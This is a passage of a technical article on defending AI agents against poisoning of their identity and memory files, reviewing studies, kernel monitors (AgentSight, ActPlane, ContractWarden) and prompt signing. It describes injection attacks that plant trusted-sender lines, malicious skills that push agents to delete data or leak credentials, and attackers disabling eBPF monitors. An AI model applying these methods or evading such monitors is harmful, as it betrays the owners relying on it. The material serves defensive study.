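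The checklist did much better. Before any consequential action, the agent had to ask whether it could trace the action to a clear instruction from the owner, whether it could undo the action, and whether the instruction made sense coming from its source. But this result probably overstates how well the checklist works. The checklist specifically warned about soft phrases such as "the usual", which the refund attack used, and one written without knowing the attacks might do worse. The study also counted any request for confirmation as a defence, so an agent that queried everything would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't report how much the checklist delayed ordinary work.

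The skill also had to be loaded. When the researchers installed it but left the agent to open it, the agent didn't, and identity attacks succeeded in 76.2% of runs.

None of the three did much against capability attacks, because many of these attacks hid harmful code in a script that came with a skill, and OpenClaw can run a script without the model reading it. Opus 4.6 acted on malicious text in a skill's instructions in only 3.3% of runs, but the malicious scripts succeeded every time. An untampered system prompt would not have stopped them, since the model never read the harmful code.

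### Protecting the files, and what it cost

Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the changes themselves. They added a rule to AGENTS.md requiring the agent to show its owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. They then sent two matched sets of requests, one with the attacks on memory and identity files and the other with legitimate updates, such as saving a contact's details.

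| Model | Attacks accepted, without and with the rule | Legitimate updates accepted, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

On average, the share of attacks accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, a reduction of about 94%. (The abstract's figure of 97% seems to be the reduction for GPT-5.4.) The share of legitimate updates accepted fell from 100% to 13.2% or less. The researchers call this a trade-off between evolution and safety, because the agent learns by writing to the same files.

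The trade-off is real, but this test overstates it. The rule required the agent to propose each lasting change and wait for approval, and the paper does not describe anyone answering the proposals. A legitimate update awaiting approval would therefore have counted as lost, even though a real owner could have approved it in a few seconds. The test also does not support the paper's conclusion that models cannot reliably distinguish attacks from legitimate updates, because the rule required them to hold back both. It does show that an agent under this rule makes very few changes by itself. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many proposals an owner is willing to read, which is a problem for approval schemes.

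The protection was also just an instruction in AGENTS.md, one of the files under attack, and it worked only when the model followed it. It would not have stopped the scheduled task in Zenity Labs' attack, which edited SOUL.md without involving the model.

### Other routes and other agents

The study covers one platform, four models and 12 scenarios that its researchers wrote by hand. They poisoned one kind of file at a time, although a real attacker could poison several at once. The most important limit is that the injections reached the agent as messages over its owner's channel. An agent has good reason to do what its owner asks, so we can't infer from the high acceptance rates in the first phase how it would respond to the same text in a stranger's email.

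Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, make this objection and test the harder route. Their attacker can only place text where an outsider plausibly could, for example in a web page or a shared document that the agent needs for its task. They measured separately how often the agent copied the attacker's text into a file, and how often it acted on text already there. For OpenClaw, averaged over GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

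| File | Agent copied the attacker's text into it | Agent acted on text planted in it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| SOUL.md | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| USER.md | 65.6% | 56.7% |

Of the three files, SOUL.md was the easiest to poison, but AGENTS.md was the most dangerous once poisoned. An operator who can lock only one file should probably choose AGENTS.md.

These rates aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a language model to generate the cases and kept only those in which the attack had already worked on a trial agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This filter removed about four in five of the attempts to poison a file. The email systems and other web applications were also simulated. The rates therefore don't measure how often a typical malicious web page would succeed, but they do show that the attack doesn't need access to the owner's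 channel.

They also show that the success of an attack depends heavily on the software around the model. With Sonnet 4.5, attacks got text into SOUL.md in 80.0% of cases on OpenClaw but only 3.3% on ZeroClaw, a similar agent built with more attention to security. Both agents completed 76.7% of the ordinary tasks in those cases. ZeroClaw did less well with some other models, and on average it completed fewer tasks than OpenClaw. The tasks didn't test whether it would still record changes its owner wanted. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) likewise reports differences between agent frameworks running the same model, with poisoned memory affecting later sessions in 30.8% to 92.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues are right that the problem comes partly from the architecture, but some architectures are evidently much safer than others.

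### Trojan's Whisper: adding a file instead of changing one

An attacker can also change the prompt without editing the owner's identity files, by publishing a skill whose hook adds another guidance file when the agent starts. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 134 popular skills that use such hooks, including one with 221,000 downloads.

They built 26 malicious skills on this principle. The added file presents a harmful action as good practice instead of ordering the agent to do it. For instance, it might describe a project's version history as clutter that is safe to remove. When the user later makes a vague request to free some disk space, the agent fills in the details from its guidance and deletes the history. A signature on SOUL.md would still be valid because the attack doesn't change that file.

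The researchers ran 26 skills with two requests each on six models, 312 runs in all, in a simulated home directory full of fake keys and projects. The abstract reports success rates from 16.0% to 64.2%, depending on the model. The introduction gives a maximum of 89% and a total of 78 requests. The abstract's figures seem more reliable because its total of 52 requests matches two for each of the 26 skills.

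The definition of success varied by skill. For ten skills, the agent had to execute harmful commands. For eight it only had to give unsafe advice, and for the other eight it only had to add an advertisement or similar text to its answer. The baseline without any injection covered only one model, DeepSeek-V3, and was above zero in three of the six categories of harm. The study therefore shows that guidance of this kind can redirect an agent, but gives only a rough idea of how much harm it adds.

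A pattern scanner and the researchers' own two-stage classifier each flagged one of the 26 malicious skills, and LLM Guard, an open-source tool, flagged none. A commercial service that scores skills from 0 to 100 gave the ten most dangerous an average of 19.75, and gave 100 to a genuine self-improvement skill that modifies the system. The scanners looked for suspicious commands, but the malicious skills consisted mostly of plausible advice.

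### How much of the identity is in the prompt?

Changing a few lines of the prompt can more than triple the rate of harm, but differences between models suggest that the prompt isn't all there is to an agent's identity. In the second phase of the main study, all four models were given the same planted text. Sonnet 4.5 acted on it in 93.1% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 60.8%. That difference has to come from the models, though the study can't separate the effect of character training from that of general ability. Some models were also less likely to change their own identity files, particularly the behavioural rules in AGENTS.md.

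A model's resistance also depends on the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest rate of harm after identity attacks in the main study, but was the most resistant of the six models in *Trojan's Whisper*. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists one set of attacks will resist others.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, one account of how training and the system prompt together affect a model's responses. In this account, a model first learns from text by and about many kinds of people, so it can express many personas. Later training selects one of these, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The system prompt then guides which persona the model expresses. The paper writes the distribution of responses as π_θ(y | x, c), where y is the response, x the user's question, c the system prompt and θ the model's weights. Rewriting SOUL.md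 changes c but not θ.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly each part holds. They gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, and wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. They trained the model to prefer answers that fit the statements, then trained it further on 12,000 transcripts in which it reflected on its own character or talked to itself. For comparison, they gave untrained copies the same personas through a system prompt.

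They then added an instruction to the user's message telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, and had a classifier guess the persona from the answer. The prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while the trained ones kept their character best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its ordinary voice and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third, so the trained character usually came back.

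This supports putting an agent's character in the weights if possible, but the evidence is limited. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than those that run most commercial agents. The classifier also mostly detected writing style, so we can't infer that a model that stays poetic under pressure would also stay loyal to its operator.

The training method also affects how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that persona prompts have less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, than on models trained to imitate examples or another model's output. The paper treats resistance to persona prompts and the ability to play a role well as separate goals, and proposes a method intended to recover that ability without losing the resistance. An agent needs both,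 because a model that ignored every persona in its prompt would limit what Priya could do with SOUL.md as well as what an attacker could.

Training may have a deeper effect than rewriting an identity file, by changing what a model takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when trained to hold one of five views of what "I" refers to, including the weights, the current instance and the whole model family. None of the five views would specify whom an agent works for.

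The model's developer can train in general habits, such as asking before sending credentials or hesitating to edit its own rules, and every customer gets the same ones. The operator has to use the prompt for facts that are specific to one business and change from month to month, such as that Harrow's agent answers to Priya and which suppliers she has approved. In the backup attack, the trained caution about credentials may well have survived, but the agent relied on USER.md to decide where it could send them.

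## Monitoring from the kernel: what it shows and what it cannot protect

An agent's own log is unreliable for detecting changes to its prompt because it contains only what the agent's software reports. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the log may show that the script ran successfully but not which files it changed. In Zenity Labs' attack, the scheduled task repeatedly overwrote SOUL.md without going through the agent's software.

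To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor inside the kernel can therefore record these actions no matter which program takes them. On Linux, developers often build such monitors with eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each of these programs before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or misuse memory.

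### How AgentSight works

System calls show what an agent did but not why. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor, released in August 2025, that also captures the text passing between the agent and its model. It works in four steps:

1. Prompts and replies travel over an encrypted connection, so a monitor on the network would capture only scrambled data. AgentSight instead attaches probes to the functions in an encryption library, such as OpenSSL, that programs call to send and receive data. The probes copy each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption.
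2. Other probes record which processes start, which files they open and which servers they connect to. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. A correlator links each reply from the model to the actions that followed. It uses the family tree of processes, the time (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply probably belongs to it) and any file name, web address or command that appears in both the reply and the system call.
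4. A second model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the combined trace and returns an assessment in plain language with a confidence score.

None of this requires the agent's developers to change their code. The first step also helps inventory the prompt, because AgentSight captures the request as it leaves the machine, after the loader, the plugins and any underlying agent such as Codex have made their additions. This only works if the program that sends the request uses an encryption library that AgentSight has probes for.

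To measure how much the monitor slows an agent, the researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with the monitor and three times without. With the monitor, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling a project 0.4%. The average is 2.9%, which the abstract reports as "less than 3%". The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, and the 4.9% increase is about one second on a 23-second task, so ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for much of it. The slowdown is evidently small, but three runs per task in each condition are too few to estimate it precisely.

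In the only injection test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The agent followed the program's README file to a web page with hidden instructions that disguised data theft as a build step. It then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, and the correlator merged them into 37. The second model's output included a high attack score for the trace and the explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

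Thirty-seven events are few enough for an investigator to read. But one detected attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and the paper reports no comparable set of harmless sessions that would show how often the second model raises false alarms. AgentSight also did not prevent the theft, and only showed how the file had left the machine.

AgentSight is better suited to two other case studies, because nothing irreversible happens in them before the second model finishes its analysis. In one, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating the same faulty web search. In the other, it detected six coding agents that were delaying each other by locking shared files.

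### Following a change from file to file

A planted line in an identity file may do its harm long after the session that wrote it, and in a different process. AgentSight's correlator has no explicit rule for that connection, as Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, point out. Their own monitor, also built with eBPF, puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads it by four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
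- A marked process marks every file it writes to.
- A marked file marks every process that reads it.
- A marked process that ends also marks its parent.

Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark. In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the same machine read it later. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent's software reports, had no record linking that read to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, with each of two ways of storing the marks. All the runs used the same scripted chain, so they show that the tracking is repeatable but don't show that it covers everything an agent might do. The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

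If Harrow's contractor discovered a malicious email, a record like this would list the files the agent had written since reading it and the programs that had read those files. That would shorten the clean-up considerably. However, the marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. They also cover everything the agent writes, including the notes it is supposed to keep, so a mark on a file doesn't mean that anything is wrong with it.

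### Two edits of the same file

Suppose Harrow's agent runs on a Linux machine with both monitors installed. On Monday, Priya asks it to add a line to SOUL.md saying that emails to tenants should include the office phone number. On Tuesday, an email from a stranger gets it to add a line saying that invoices from Northgate Plumbing already have approval. The monitors would record roughly this:

| What they record | Monday | Tuesday |
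|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent | The agent |
| User account | Priya's | Priya's |
| File opened for writing | SOUL.md | SOUL.md |
| Result of the write | Success | Success |
| Text sent to the model beforehand | Priya's request for the new line | Priya's request to deal with the email, followed by the email |

The kernel events are the same on both days. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a write based on sound reasoning and one based on a poisoned memory as "identical at the syscall boundary". An alert for every change to SOUL.md would fire on both days, while ignoring these changes would miss the attack.

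Only the captured text differs. Someone reading it could probably work out what had happened, which they couldn't do from the file's modification time. But they couldn't tell from the text alone whether the change was legitimate. For Monday's change, they would also need to know whether the message came from Priya or from someone using her name, as in the *Agents of Chaos* test. For Tuesday's, they would need to know whether she had ever told the agent to take instructions from that sender. Integrity depends on who is entitled to change the text, which neither monitor records.

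Timing is another problem, because the program is already sending a prompt when AgentSight's probe copies it. The assessment comes even later, since the second model is so slow and costly that AgentSight runs it separately from the agent's work. If the stranger's line enters SOUL.md on Tuesday afternoon and the loader puts it into a new prompt on Wednesday morning, the record protects Harrow only if somebody acts on it overnight.

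AgentSight's record also covers only the machine it runs on. If a provider runs the model on its own servers, those servers apply the chat template and may add further instructions. AgentSight captures the request and the reply, but not the exact tokens the model received or which model produced the answer. Evidence of either would have to come from the provider, for instance through remote attestation.

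The analyst model, which judges the trace, also reads untrusted text. The trace has to include the stranger's email to explain the agent's behaviour, so the words that misled the agent also reach the analyst. The analyst's separate instructions may help it resist them, but the researchers didn't test this. A misled analyst would do less damage than a misled agent, because it only writes assessments.

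Finally, the monitor itself needs protection. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they observe "tamper-proof", which is too strong. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, reports a security exercise in which malicious activity went unnoticed because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls. His company, Invary, sells a product that checks for this, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the problem is real, because an attacker with administrator rights can interfere with a monitor in the kernel. The agent should therefore never run with those rights on a machine whose logs the owner intends to trust.

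### What the kernel can decide

A monitor that blocked actions before they took effect would avoid the timing problem, but it would need rules for what to block. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check an agent's actions in this way, and it gives a useful account of which rules the kernel can apply. It separates actions that are always forbidden, such as connecting to a known malicious server, from actions that may be allowed or forbidden depending on context. Reading customer records and sending email may each be fine, but sending email straight after reading the records may be a leak. Deleting records looks dangerous unless the user has just asked the agent to delete them. When the system has too little information to decide, it should hold the action until it has more.

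Errico considers four designs and rates kernel enforcement the hardest to bypass. He also finds it well suited to blocking forbidden actions, because fixed rules about file paths, network addresses and system calls can describe them. The kernel has no access to the user's request or the meaning of the action, so it can't decide cases that depend on context. Under the specification, vendors must not claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone, and should use it as a backstop for a mechanism that has that information.

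The kernel can stop the agent from ever editing SOUL.md, but it can't limit the agent to edits that Priya asks for.

The specification is not backed by experiments, and its claim that the kernel has no access to session context is too strong, because an eBPF program can store information about earlier events and use it later. Errico gives the example of a leak in which an agent reads sensitive files and then sends data out. The kernel can stop this if someone has listed the files beforehand, as ContractWarden does. The kernel can apply any rule written in terms of files, programs, connections and the order of events, but not a rule about what a sentence means or what a person wanted.

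*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,361 rules for agents in the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of 64 popular software projects. About 45%, such as never pushing code to the main branch, concerned events that the kernel can check. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Most of the checkable rules were too vague to use as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" becomes a kernel rule only after someone works out which command runs the tests.

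### ContractWarden: refusing by contract

AgentSight's probes observe system calls without affecting them. Linux also has security hooks, points where a security module can block a request before the kernel carries it out. An eBPF program can attach to these hooks and stop the agent from opening a file by returning an error.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as Agent-Warden, uses the same hooks. A person lists the files and folders that matter and sets each to "allow", "deny" or "no_egress", which lets the agent read the file but then blocks its network access. A model may suggest the settings, but the person makes the final choice for each. The agent's process cannot start until the kernel has the complete contract, and if any part of the installation fails, the process never starts.

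The "no_egress" setting has to follow the information around, or the agent could read a file in one process and send it from another. ContractWarden therefore gives each process or file x a state S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩. L(x) is the set of tasks that have influenced x, and E(x) is 1 if x carries the network ban and 0 otherwise. When a process P reads a file O, or gains write access to it, the kernel updates the states as follows:

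- Reading: S(P) ← S(P) ⊔ S(O)
- Writing: S(O) ← S(O) ⊔ S(P)

The symbol ⊔ means that the kernel merges the two sets of tasks and sets E to 1 if either value was 1. The agent cannot change E from 1 back to 0. ContractWarden checks for the ban when a process opens a connection and again whenever it sends data, so the ban also applies to connections opened before the agent read the file.

The researchers wrote 19 security tests and ran each one 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests used scripts in place of the agent and cover only the kinds of access that the prototype handles. The results show that the kernel enforced the contract it received. The researchers leave the question of whether people write good contracts to future user studies.

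The system slowed file operations by 12% to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a physical one. The test workloads did almost nothing except open and read files. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, so its overall slowdown would probably be far smaller.

An identity file such as SOUL.md needs a setting that permits reading but blocks writing, so none of the three settings quite suits it. With "allow", the agent can edit the file. With "deny", nothing inside the restricted task can open it, so the loader would have to run outside that task. With "no_egress", the loader could read the file but then couldn't send the prompt to a remote model, because the prototype has no list of permitted destinations.

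Ordinary file permissions can stop an agent from changing SOUL.md. If the file and its folder belong to a different user account, the kernel lets the agent's account read the file but not write to it. But personal agents such as OpenClaw commonly run under their owner's account, where the kernel treats the agent's edits the same as the owner's.

### ActPlane: rules for the agent's processes

ActPlane, whose team includes three of the AgentSight researchers, applies its rules to the agent's process and all its descendants, whichever account they run under. Harrow's contractor could write a rule that blocks the agent from writing to SOUL.md while still letting Priya edit the file in her own text editor. A privileged program loads the most important rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself later, but it can't remove or weaken the ones already in place.

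A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" prevents the operation, "kill" ends the process just after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. For an identity file the contractor would need "block", because "kill" would take effect after the file had been written. Rules can also depend on the order of events. One example from the paper stops a coding agent from committing code unless the tests have succeeded since the last edit.

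Zheng and colleagues first tested ActPlane on recorded coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. It handled 86 of them correctly, compared with 38 to 44 for three methods that look only at the agent's tool calls. Most of the difference came from sessions in which a script performed the forbidden action. The other methods caught almost none of the actions hidden behind a harmless-looking command, whereas ActPlane recorded what the script did. A language model graded the outcomes, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades by hand.

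ActPlane was then tested with an agent on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that called for something unsafe, such as copying credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Beforehand, another model wrote kernel rules for each task based on its description. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The 28 unsafe cases it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes inside an online service, none of which the kernel rules covered.

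The 74% figure doesn't carry over to prompt injection. In these tasks the assignment itself contained the danger, so the model could take it into account when writing the rules, whereas an injected email arrives after the rules are in place. The result is more encouraging for a fixed target such as SOUL.md, because the contractor knows in advance which file to protect.

ActPlane added 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session and at most 8.4% to a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel. Cui and colleagues measured far higher overhead in their file-reading tests, between 33% and 61% on the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical one. Both results can be right, because the file-reading tests consist of exactly the operations that ActPlane has to check. Cui and colleagues also ran ActPlane once on each of their 19 security tests, and it fully passed nine. They acknowledge designing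 the tests around ContractWarden's aims, and several of the other ten involved features that ActPlane handles differently or doesn't offer.

ActPlane guarantees checks only on the agent's own processes and their descendants, a limit that matters after a rewrite. The guarantee doesn't cover a job that the operating system's scheduler starts later, so the contractor should also block the agent from creating scheduled jobs. The rules for the 361 tasks included such restrictions where the description called for them.

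All these tools are built for Linux. Zenity Labs staged their attack on Windows, and Wang and colleagues ran their test agent on a Mac. An owner running an agent on either system would need equivalent tools.

### AgentKernel: adding a judgement about intent

Zou and colleagues propose to give the kernel the information that Errico finds missing. In their design, software outside the agent labels every piece of text with its source and keeps the label when the agent stores the text in memory. Before each tool call, this software lists the files and addresses the call should need, based on the agent's permissions, the tool's declared requirements and the labels on the text behind the request. It then installs the list in the kernel, which restricts the tool and all its child processes to those files and addresses.

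In principle, this would distinguish Monday's edit from Tuesday's, because a request based on Priya's message could produce a list that includes SOUL.md, while a request based on a stranger's email could produce one that doesn't.

*AgentKernel* is a design paper and has no results yet to show that the system works. Zou and colleagues say that tests of its speed and security are still to come. The kernel would enforce each list reliably, but the list is only as good as the labels and judgements behind it. Fixed rules handle the simpler decisions, while language models filter suspicious text and assess ambiguous requests. The researchers admit that they don't know how well these models withstand attack. They also warn that carefully written text could blur the boundary between trusted and untrusted passages, so that a poisoned note gets too high a level of trust. Moving these decisions outside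 the agent is an improvement, but the design doesn't settle how to make them reliably.

### Checking the file itself

Linux also has two general-purpose features that protect a file's contents from changes by any program. Both use cryptographic hashes, as code signing does.

The first is Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) appraisal. For each file that the administrator's policy covers, the file system stores a reference value, either a hash or a digital signature. When a program opens the file, the kernel hashes the contents, checks the hash against the reference value, and refuses access if the check fails.

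The protection depends on whether the reference value is a plain hash or a signature. The kernel updates a plain hash after an ordinary write, so the agent's edit would pass the next check. A hash therefore mainly catches changes made while the system wasn't running, for example by someone who removed the disk. The kernel can't update a signature, because the private key is elsewhere, so it refuses to open a signed SOUL.md for writing. The agent could still delete the file and put another in its place, but if the policy requires a signature, the loader couldn't open a replacement that the owner hadn't signed.

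Once someone turns on the other feature, fs-verity, for a finished file, the kernel refuses all further writes to that file. It also divides the contents into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes until one value represents the whole file. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against these hashes, which also catches damage or tampering on the disk itself. But fs-verity only protects the contents of that particular file, and doesn't guarantee that the file called SOUL.md is still the one the owner protected. Something, such as the loader or an IMA policy, has to compare the file's hash with the expected value.

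Either feature would suit SOUL.md or AGENTS.md if the owner rarely changes them, but both would be unusable for MEMORY.md, which the agent has to update as it works.

They also leave two jobs to the loader. The first is to stop when it can't open a file. Some loaders might treat the file as missing and start the agent without it, so tampering would remove Priya's boundaries instead of rewriting them. The contractor therefore needs to check that the loader stops. The second job is to check the assembled prompt, because the kernel checks only the files. If an OpenClaw hook replaces the text of SOUL.md during assembly, or the loader cuts the file short, the file on disk still passes every check. A signed list of everything that belongs in the prompt would help with this only if the loader checked the assembled text against it.

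### How much of the objection holds

"Observability without integrity" accurately describes AgentSight and Agent-Warden, which record changes to SOUL.md and can help somebody undo them but never refuse them. The kernel can also protect integrity, because a rule or a frozen file can keep the stored text unchanged even when the agent tries to edit it. A kernel rule doesn't depend on the model and also applies to the agent's scripts, unlike the instruction to ask before editing that Wang and colleagues tested.

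The objection still holds for legitimate changes, because a system call doesn't show whether Priya wanted the edit. A rule that blocks Tuesday's line about Northgate Plumbing also blocks Monday's line about the phone number. This is a minor inconvenience for a file that changes twice a year, since Priya can edit it herself. It is a much bigger problem for an agent that learns by rewriting its own instructions, unless some other system passes on her approval.

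Protecting the files also doesn't prevent an override, which leaves them unchanged. The kernel can still limit the damage if it involves a listed file or a forbidden address. It can't do so if the agent pays Northgate Plumbing instead of the approved plumber, because both payments go over the same encrypted connection to the same payment service.

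## Signing the prompt at release and checking it at load

Unlike a kernel rule, a digital signature can go with the file and show that Priya approved it. If she signs the finished text with a private key the agent can't reach, the loader can refuse any version without a valid signature. The agent may still be able to change SOUL.md, but the loader won't load those changes into the next prompt.

At least two security companies now promote this as "prompt signing". Keyfactor's guide for customers, *What is Prompt Signing?*, describes the security model as identical to code signing's, and Encryption Consulting promises the same guarantees. The comparison holds up well for stored text. But Keyfactor goes too far in claiming that signing fixes the gap behind prompt injection at its root. As Keyfactor concedes in the same guide, a signature doesn't show that an instruction is safe, and signing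 doesn't cover the documents and tool results that the agent reads after launch.

### Release and load

Harrow's IT contractor would release a prompt in five steps:

1. Fix the exact bytes. Choose one text encoding and one style of line ending, and keep every later program from reformatting the files.
2. Scan and review the text, including any characters that don't show on screen.
3. Write a manifest, a short file that lists the hash of every piece of the prompt and the conditions for using it.
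4. Sign the manifest. One signature protects every file on the list, because changing a file changes its hash.
5. Record the signature in a log that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions.

The manifest might contain the following:

| Entry | Harrow's value | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules | Hash of the rules template | Changed rules |
| Identity files | Hashes of SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | A changed role or a new trusted party |
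| Tool descriptions | A hash for each, including pay_invoice | A tool maker rewording a description later |
| Blanks | The values that each blank may take | Instructions hidden in a name or date |
| Agent and model | The office agent, with the model the contractor tested | Use of a genuine prompt in the wrong place |
| Version | 7 | A return to an older prompt |
| Expiry | 31 December | A machine that never learns of newer versions |

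MEMORY.md is missing because the agent has to write to it. The loader would still add it to the prompt, but as unsigned text.

Each time the agent starts, the loader does the following:

1. Check the manifest's signature against a public key that the loader already holds.
2. Check the version, the expiry date, and the names of the agent and model.
3. Read each file into memory once, hash that copy and compare it with the manifest. Stop if a file differs, is missing or isn't on the list.
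4. Check the values for the blanks and fill them in.
5. Build the prompt from the copies in memory.

If any check fails, the loader records the failure and doesn't start the agent.

The loader reads each file only once because an attacker could swap the file between the check and a second read. It should also reject a file that is too long, whereas OpenClaw's loader would truncate it. The checks take far less time than a single reply from the model, so an agent that rebuilds its prompt for every run can repeat them each time.

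Signing doesn't protect the prompt if the agent can edit the loader, replace the public key or switch off the check, so all three must be controlled by a user account that the agent can't use. The loader must also never take the public key from the file it is checking, because an attacker who replaced the file could replace the key too. The open-source tool described in *A Python package for signing agent setups* stores a copy of the key in its signature file, but the program that verifies the signature uses its own key instead.

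*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a loader for skills that works in much the same way and stops at the first error. The loader also checks what each signer may approve, so a valid signature from the wrong person fails. It finishes these checks before the agent reads anything from outside. The operator then locks the list of trusted signers, and the agent can't edit a loaded skill during the session without a person's approval. The order matters because an attacker could otherwise use an email to get the agent to add the attacker's key to the list.

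If the agent refuses to start when the check fails, anyone who can change one byte of SOUL.md can keep it offline. The scheduled task in Zenity Labs' attack would change the file every two minutes. For an agent that can pay invoices, an outage is usually better than running on the attacker's text. The contractor can shorten the outage by keeping a spare copy of the current release in a folder the agent can't write to.

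### A template with two blanks

Suppose the operator's part of Harrow's prompt is this template:

```
You are the office assistant of Harrow Lettings.
Today's date is {date}.
You are talking to {user_name}.
```

Call the template T and its hash H(T) = d₀. The contractor puts d₀ in the manifest. The loader would get these results for some variants:

| Text that the loader hashes | Hash | Matches d₀? |
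|---|---|---|
| The template exactly as signed | d₀ | Yes |
| One extra space after "is" in the second line | d₁ | No |
| The first "a" in "Harrow" swapped for the Cyrillic letter that looks identical | d₂ | No |
| Windows line endings in place of Unix ones | d₃ | No |
| Blanks filled in for Priya on 5 October | d₄ | No |
| Blanks filled in for Priya on 6 October | d₅ | No |

The check fails on any change, whether it's an extra space or a new rule about payments. This makes the check reliable, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the change, but a text editor can stop the agent just by converting the line endings. Keyfactor warns that every program that handles a signed prompt has to preserve its encoding and line endings. A loader that tidied the text before hashing it would also have to give the model the tidied version.

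The last two rows cause more trouble because the finished prompt changes with each user and each day. The contractor can't sign a new one every morning for each staff member. Putting the private key on the agent's machine would let the loader sign each prompt automatically, but the signature would then show only that the loader had produced the text.

The better solution is to sign the template and limit what can go in the blanks. Let M be the manifest, s its signature and pk the contractor's public key. The loader fills in the values x_date and x_name only if all four of these conditions hold:

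- Verify(pk, M, s) = 1
- H(T) = d₀
- x_date ∈ D
- x_name ∈ N

D is the set of dates in the form 2026-10-05, and the loader takes the value from the computer's clock. N is a list, stored in the signed manifest, of Harrow's staff. Without N, someone who could choose their own display name could add a sentence to it saying that invoices from Northgate Plumbing are already approved. The template's hash would still match, and the loader would put the sentence among the operator's rules.

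Attackers have exploited the same weakness in signed software. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), whose author managed code signing at Microsoft around 2001, describes how they used ScreenConnect, a remote-support program made by ConnectWise. Its installer kept its settings, including the address of the server it connected to, in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover. Attackers changed the address to their own server and offered the installer on a fake website as the desktop app of River, a financial company. Windows showed no warning because ConnectWise's signature was still valid.

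Some blanks cannot be limited this way. For example, a summary of the day's appointments could contain almost any sentence, so it belongs outside the signed rules, with the other information the agent reads.

### Tool descriptions and their exact bytes

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to ask a server which tools it offers. The server replies in JSON, a text format for structured data in which spacing and field order don't affect the meaning. Two replies can therefore describe the same tool in different bytes and have different hashes.

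*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a single form for any piece of JSON. Software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields, writes numbers in one notation and encodes the result as UTF-8. It doesn't change letters, even when Unicode has two ways to write the same one. For example, "ë" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate mark, and the two versions have different hashes. If a program converts one into the other between signing and loading, the loader will reject a harmless file, so all the software that handles the file must leave such characters unchanged.

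The standard also forbids two fields with the same name. If a tool had two descriptions, the program checking the signature might use the first while the agent's software used the second. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) gives an example of such a disagreement from XML, an older format. The address barney@latacora.com.evil.com contains a comment just before ".evil.com". The signature check drops the comment and approves the full address, but a faulty login program stops at the comment and gets barney@latacora.com.

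Latacora's alternative of attaching the exact bytes that someone signed avoids the conversion. Harrow's contractor could do this by saving the payment server's reply at release and having the loader use the saved copy. The loader would then detect any difference in the server's current description without passing the new wording to the model.

### Who holds the key, and what happens if it leaks

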